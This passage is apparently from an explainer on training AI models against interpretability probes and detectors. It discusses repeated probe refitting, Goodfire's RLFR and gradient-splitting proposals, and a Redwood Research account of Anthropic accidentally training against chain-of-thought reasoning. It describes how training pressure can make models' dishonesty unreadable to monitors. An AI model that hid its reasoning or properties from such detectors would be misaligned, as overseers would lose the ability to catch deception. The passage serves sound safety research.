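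Nanda worries more about probes that developers refit throughout training. A policy trained against a frozen probe might change how it represents a property, but a newly fitted probe could probably still read it. Each refit lets the probe read the changed representation, so repeated refitting may eventually favour a policy in which no probe can read the property. One reply is that each refit carries the same risk as the first, and a model that stayed readable once will probably stay readable again. If Nanda is right, however, refitting is the best remedy for a probe's mistakes but also the most dangerous for later inspection. Refitting a probe that scores maths answers may be worth that risk because people can check the answers in other ways, but the case for refitting a probe that detects dishonesty is much weaker.

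Goodfire, whose researchers developed RLFR, argues for methods that make the intended behaviour easier to learn than evasion. It has also proposed splitting the gradient into meaningful parts and choosing which to apply, which differs from penalising a model for its detected thoughts. *goodfire and training on interpretability* records the objection that any such pressure eventually degrades the method used to apply it, and notes that one reader is unsure whether Goodfire's approach avoids this. Other critics focus on the burden of proof. They expect companies to adopt a useful technique unless someone has already shown that it hides misbehaviour, which is hard to do without a detector that training hasn't affected.

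Developers can also train against a detector by accident, even if they intend to leave it untouched. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes how Anthropic mistakenly put training pressure on its models' written reasoning. It warns that developers can do the same to many other measures they meant to hold out, for instance by training on examples that resemble their test scenarios. Choosing checkpoints by a held-out score also puts some pressure on that score, so a developer who uses one measure to decide when to stop training needs a different one for the final check.
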